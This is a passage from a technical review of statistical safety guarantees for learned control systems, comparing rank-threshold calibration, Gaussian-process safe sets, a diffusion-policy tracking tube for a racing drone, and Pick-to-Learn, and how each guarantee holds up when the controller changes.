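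The first test used dynamics drawn from the assumed process. With 100 observations and a 10% error rate, the method found 75% of the true safe set and included no unsafe states. An earlier method, which uses one constant to limit how fast the dynamics can change, found 51%, even though the team had computed its constant from the true dynamics.

On a random polynomial system with 50 observations, the method found 92% of the safe set with a smooth kernel and 57% with a rougher one, while the earlier method found 11%. All the computed sets were inside the true safe set. But the theorem for the rank rule requires checking every state-action pair on the grid, and the team checked 10,000 of 100 million, so the formal guarantee does not cover this single success on one system. Both systems tested had two-dimensional states, and the calculation still needs a grid.

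### A tube around one trajectory

Another way to bound a region is to limit how far the system can drift from a single planned path. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated racing drone. Its diffusion policy sums separate score corrections for track and gate size, so it can fly combinations of the two that it never trained on.

The bound follows an error in the score through to the drone's position. If the score is wrong by at most ε, the planned action is wrong by at most Cε, where C measures how much the denoising steps amplify the error. A tracking controller then flies the plan. At each step it shrinks the existing deviation by a factor λ < 1, while the wrong action adds up to BCε and disturbances add up to w. The deviation therefore settles within a tube of radius

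R = (BCε + w)/(1 − λ)

If the planned path goes through the centre of each gate and R is smaller than half the gate's width, the drone passes every gate.

With the paper's values for B, λ and w, this becomes R = 0.5Cε + 0.1 metres. On one training task, C is about 4.0 and ε about 1.7, which gives the tube a radius of about 3.6 m, but half the gate's width is only 0.76 m. The radius was too large on all 20 tasks, although the drone passed 98 of 104 gates. Mitra and colleagues therefore call the tube a robustness diagnostic, not a guarantee of success. They also calculated a radius of 0.59 m from the amplification they observed, but this is not a bound, because the largest deviation they saw between two versions of the policy's flights was 2.37 m. B, λ and w were also defaults that the team had not measured on the simulated drone.

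Error on the training data can't fill this gap. The theorem requires the largest score error over all actions, noise levels and observations, whereas the training loss estimates the average squared error. If the score is off by 10 in 1% of cases and exact otherwise, the average squared error is only 1. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge this and look for the worst error along the planned denoising path, but the largest error in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum. Their measurement also appears to compare two outputs of the same network, which would leave out any error the two share.

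Errors are also likely to be larger on new tasks. The average gap between the combined score and the network's direct output for the same task was 0.45 on training tasks and 1.08 on unseen combinations. The theorem includes a term for task changes, but it relies on limits on how strongly the network responds to each factor, which must also hold for the new combinations.

### When the new controller takes over

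These guarantees rest on different assumptions about what is random.

| Method | What is random | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank threshold | The calibration states and the next state, all from one source | How often the region rejects a new state |
| Diffusion-based reachable set (Huang and colleagues) | Starting states and inputs | The share of states missed at each time step |
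| Pick-to-Learn (Paccagnan and colleagues) | The data points, drawn independently from one source | How often the design fails on a new point |
| Gaussian-process safe set (Oh and colleagues) | The unknown dynamics | The probability that the whole set is safe |
| Tube (Mitra and colleagues) | Nothing, since it assumes worst-case limits | The distance from the planned path |

A new controller invalidates the first kind of guarantee most directly. In the log of car speeds, a threshold that rejects 5% of the recorded states accepts speeds from about 6.1 to 13.9 m/s. If a new controller averages 13 m/s with the same spread, the region rejects about 32% of the new states. A filter would intervene much more often than the engineer expected, and each intervention would change the distribution of states again.

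Recalibrating on the new controller's runs would restore the 5%, but only by raising the upper limit to about 16.3 m/s. The rank rule would raise the limit even if the runs at those speeds had ended in crashes.

If the new controller's concentrability coefficient is 50, a threshold with an error rate of 0.1% on the old data has an error rate of at most 5% on the new data. The rank rule requires at least 999 calibration points to set a threshold with that 0.1% rate.

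Huang and colleagues' random inputs help somewhat, because they can include commands the new controller might choose. But a region that misses 0.1% of the states under random inputs could miss far more under a controller that keeps choosing the same unusual command. For the Duffing oscillator, Huang and colleagues also prove that the missed area is at most 0.004, while the set of starting states has an area of 4. This limit doesn't depend on how often the system visits each state, but it applies only to the forcing used in the simulation.

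The Gaussian-process guarantee doesn't have this problem, since changing the controller doesn't change the dynamics. Where the old controller collected little data, Σ is large and the safe set usually shrinks. The guarantee relies on an assumption about how smooth the dynamics are instead of one about how often the system visits each state.

Pick-to-Learn can also be used when the controller changes, provided the controller doesn't influence the data points. Paccagnan and colleagues give the example of recorded disturbances, such as the gusts that hit an aircraft. The engineer can replay the same gusts against each new controller and certify how often the aircraft stays within limits. This requires a model accurate enough to replay them, and it works because gusts don't depend on how the aircraft flies. Recordings of other drivers around a car's old controller aren't an independent sample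 of what the new one will face, because drivers react to how the car is driven.
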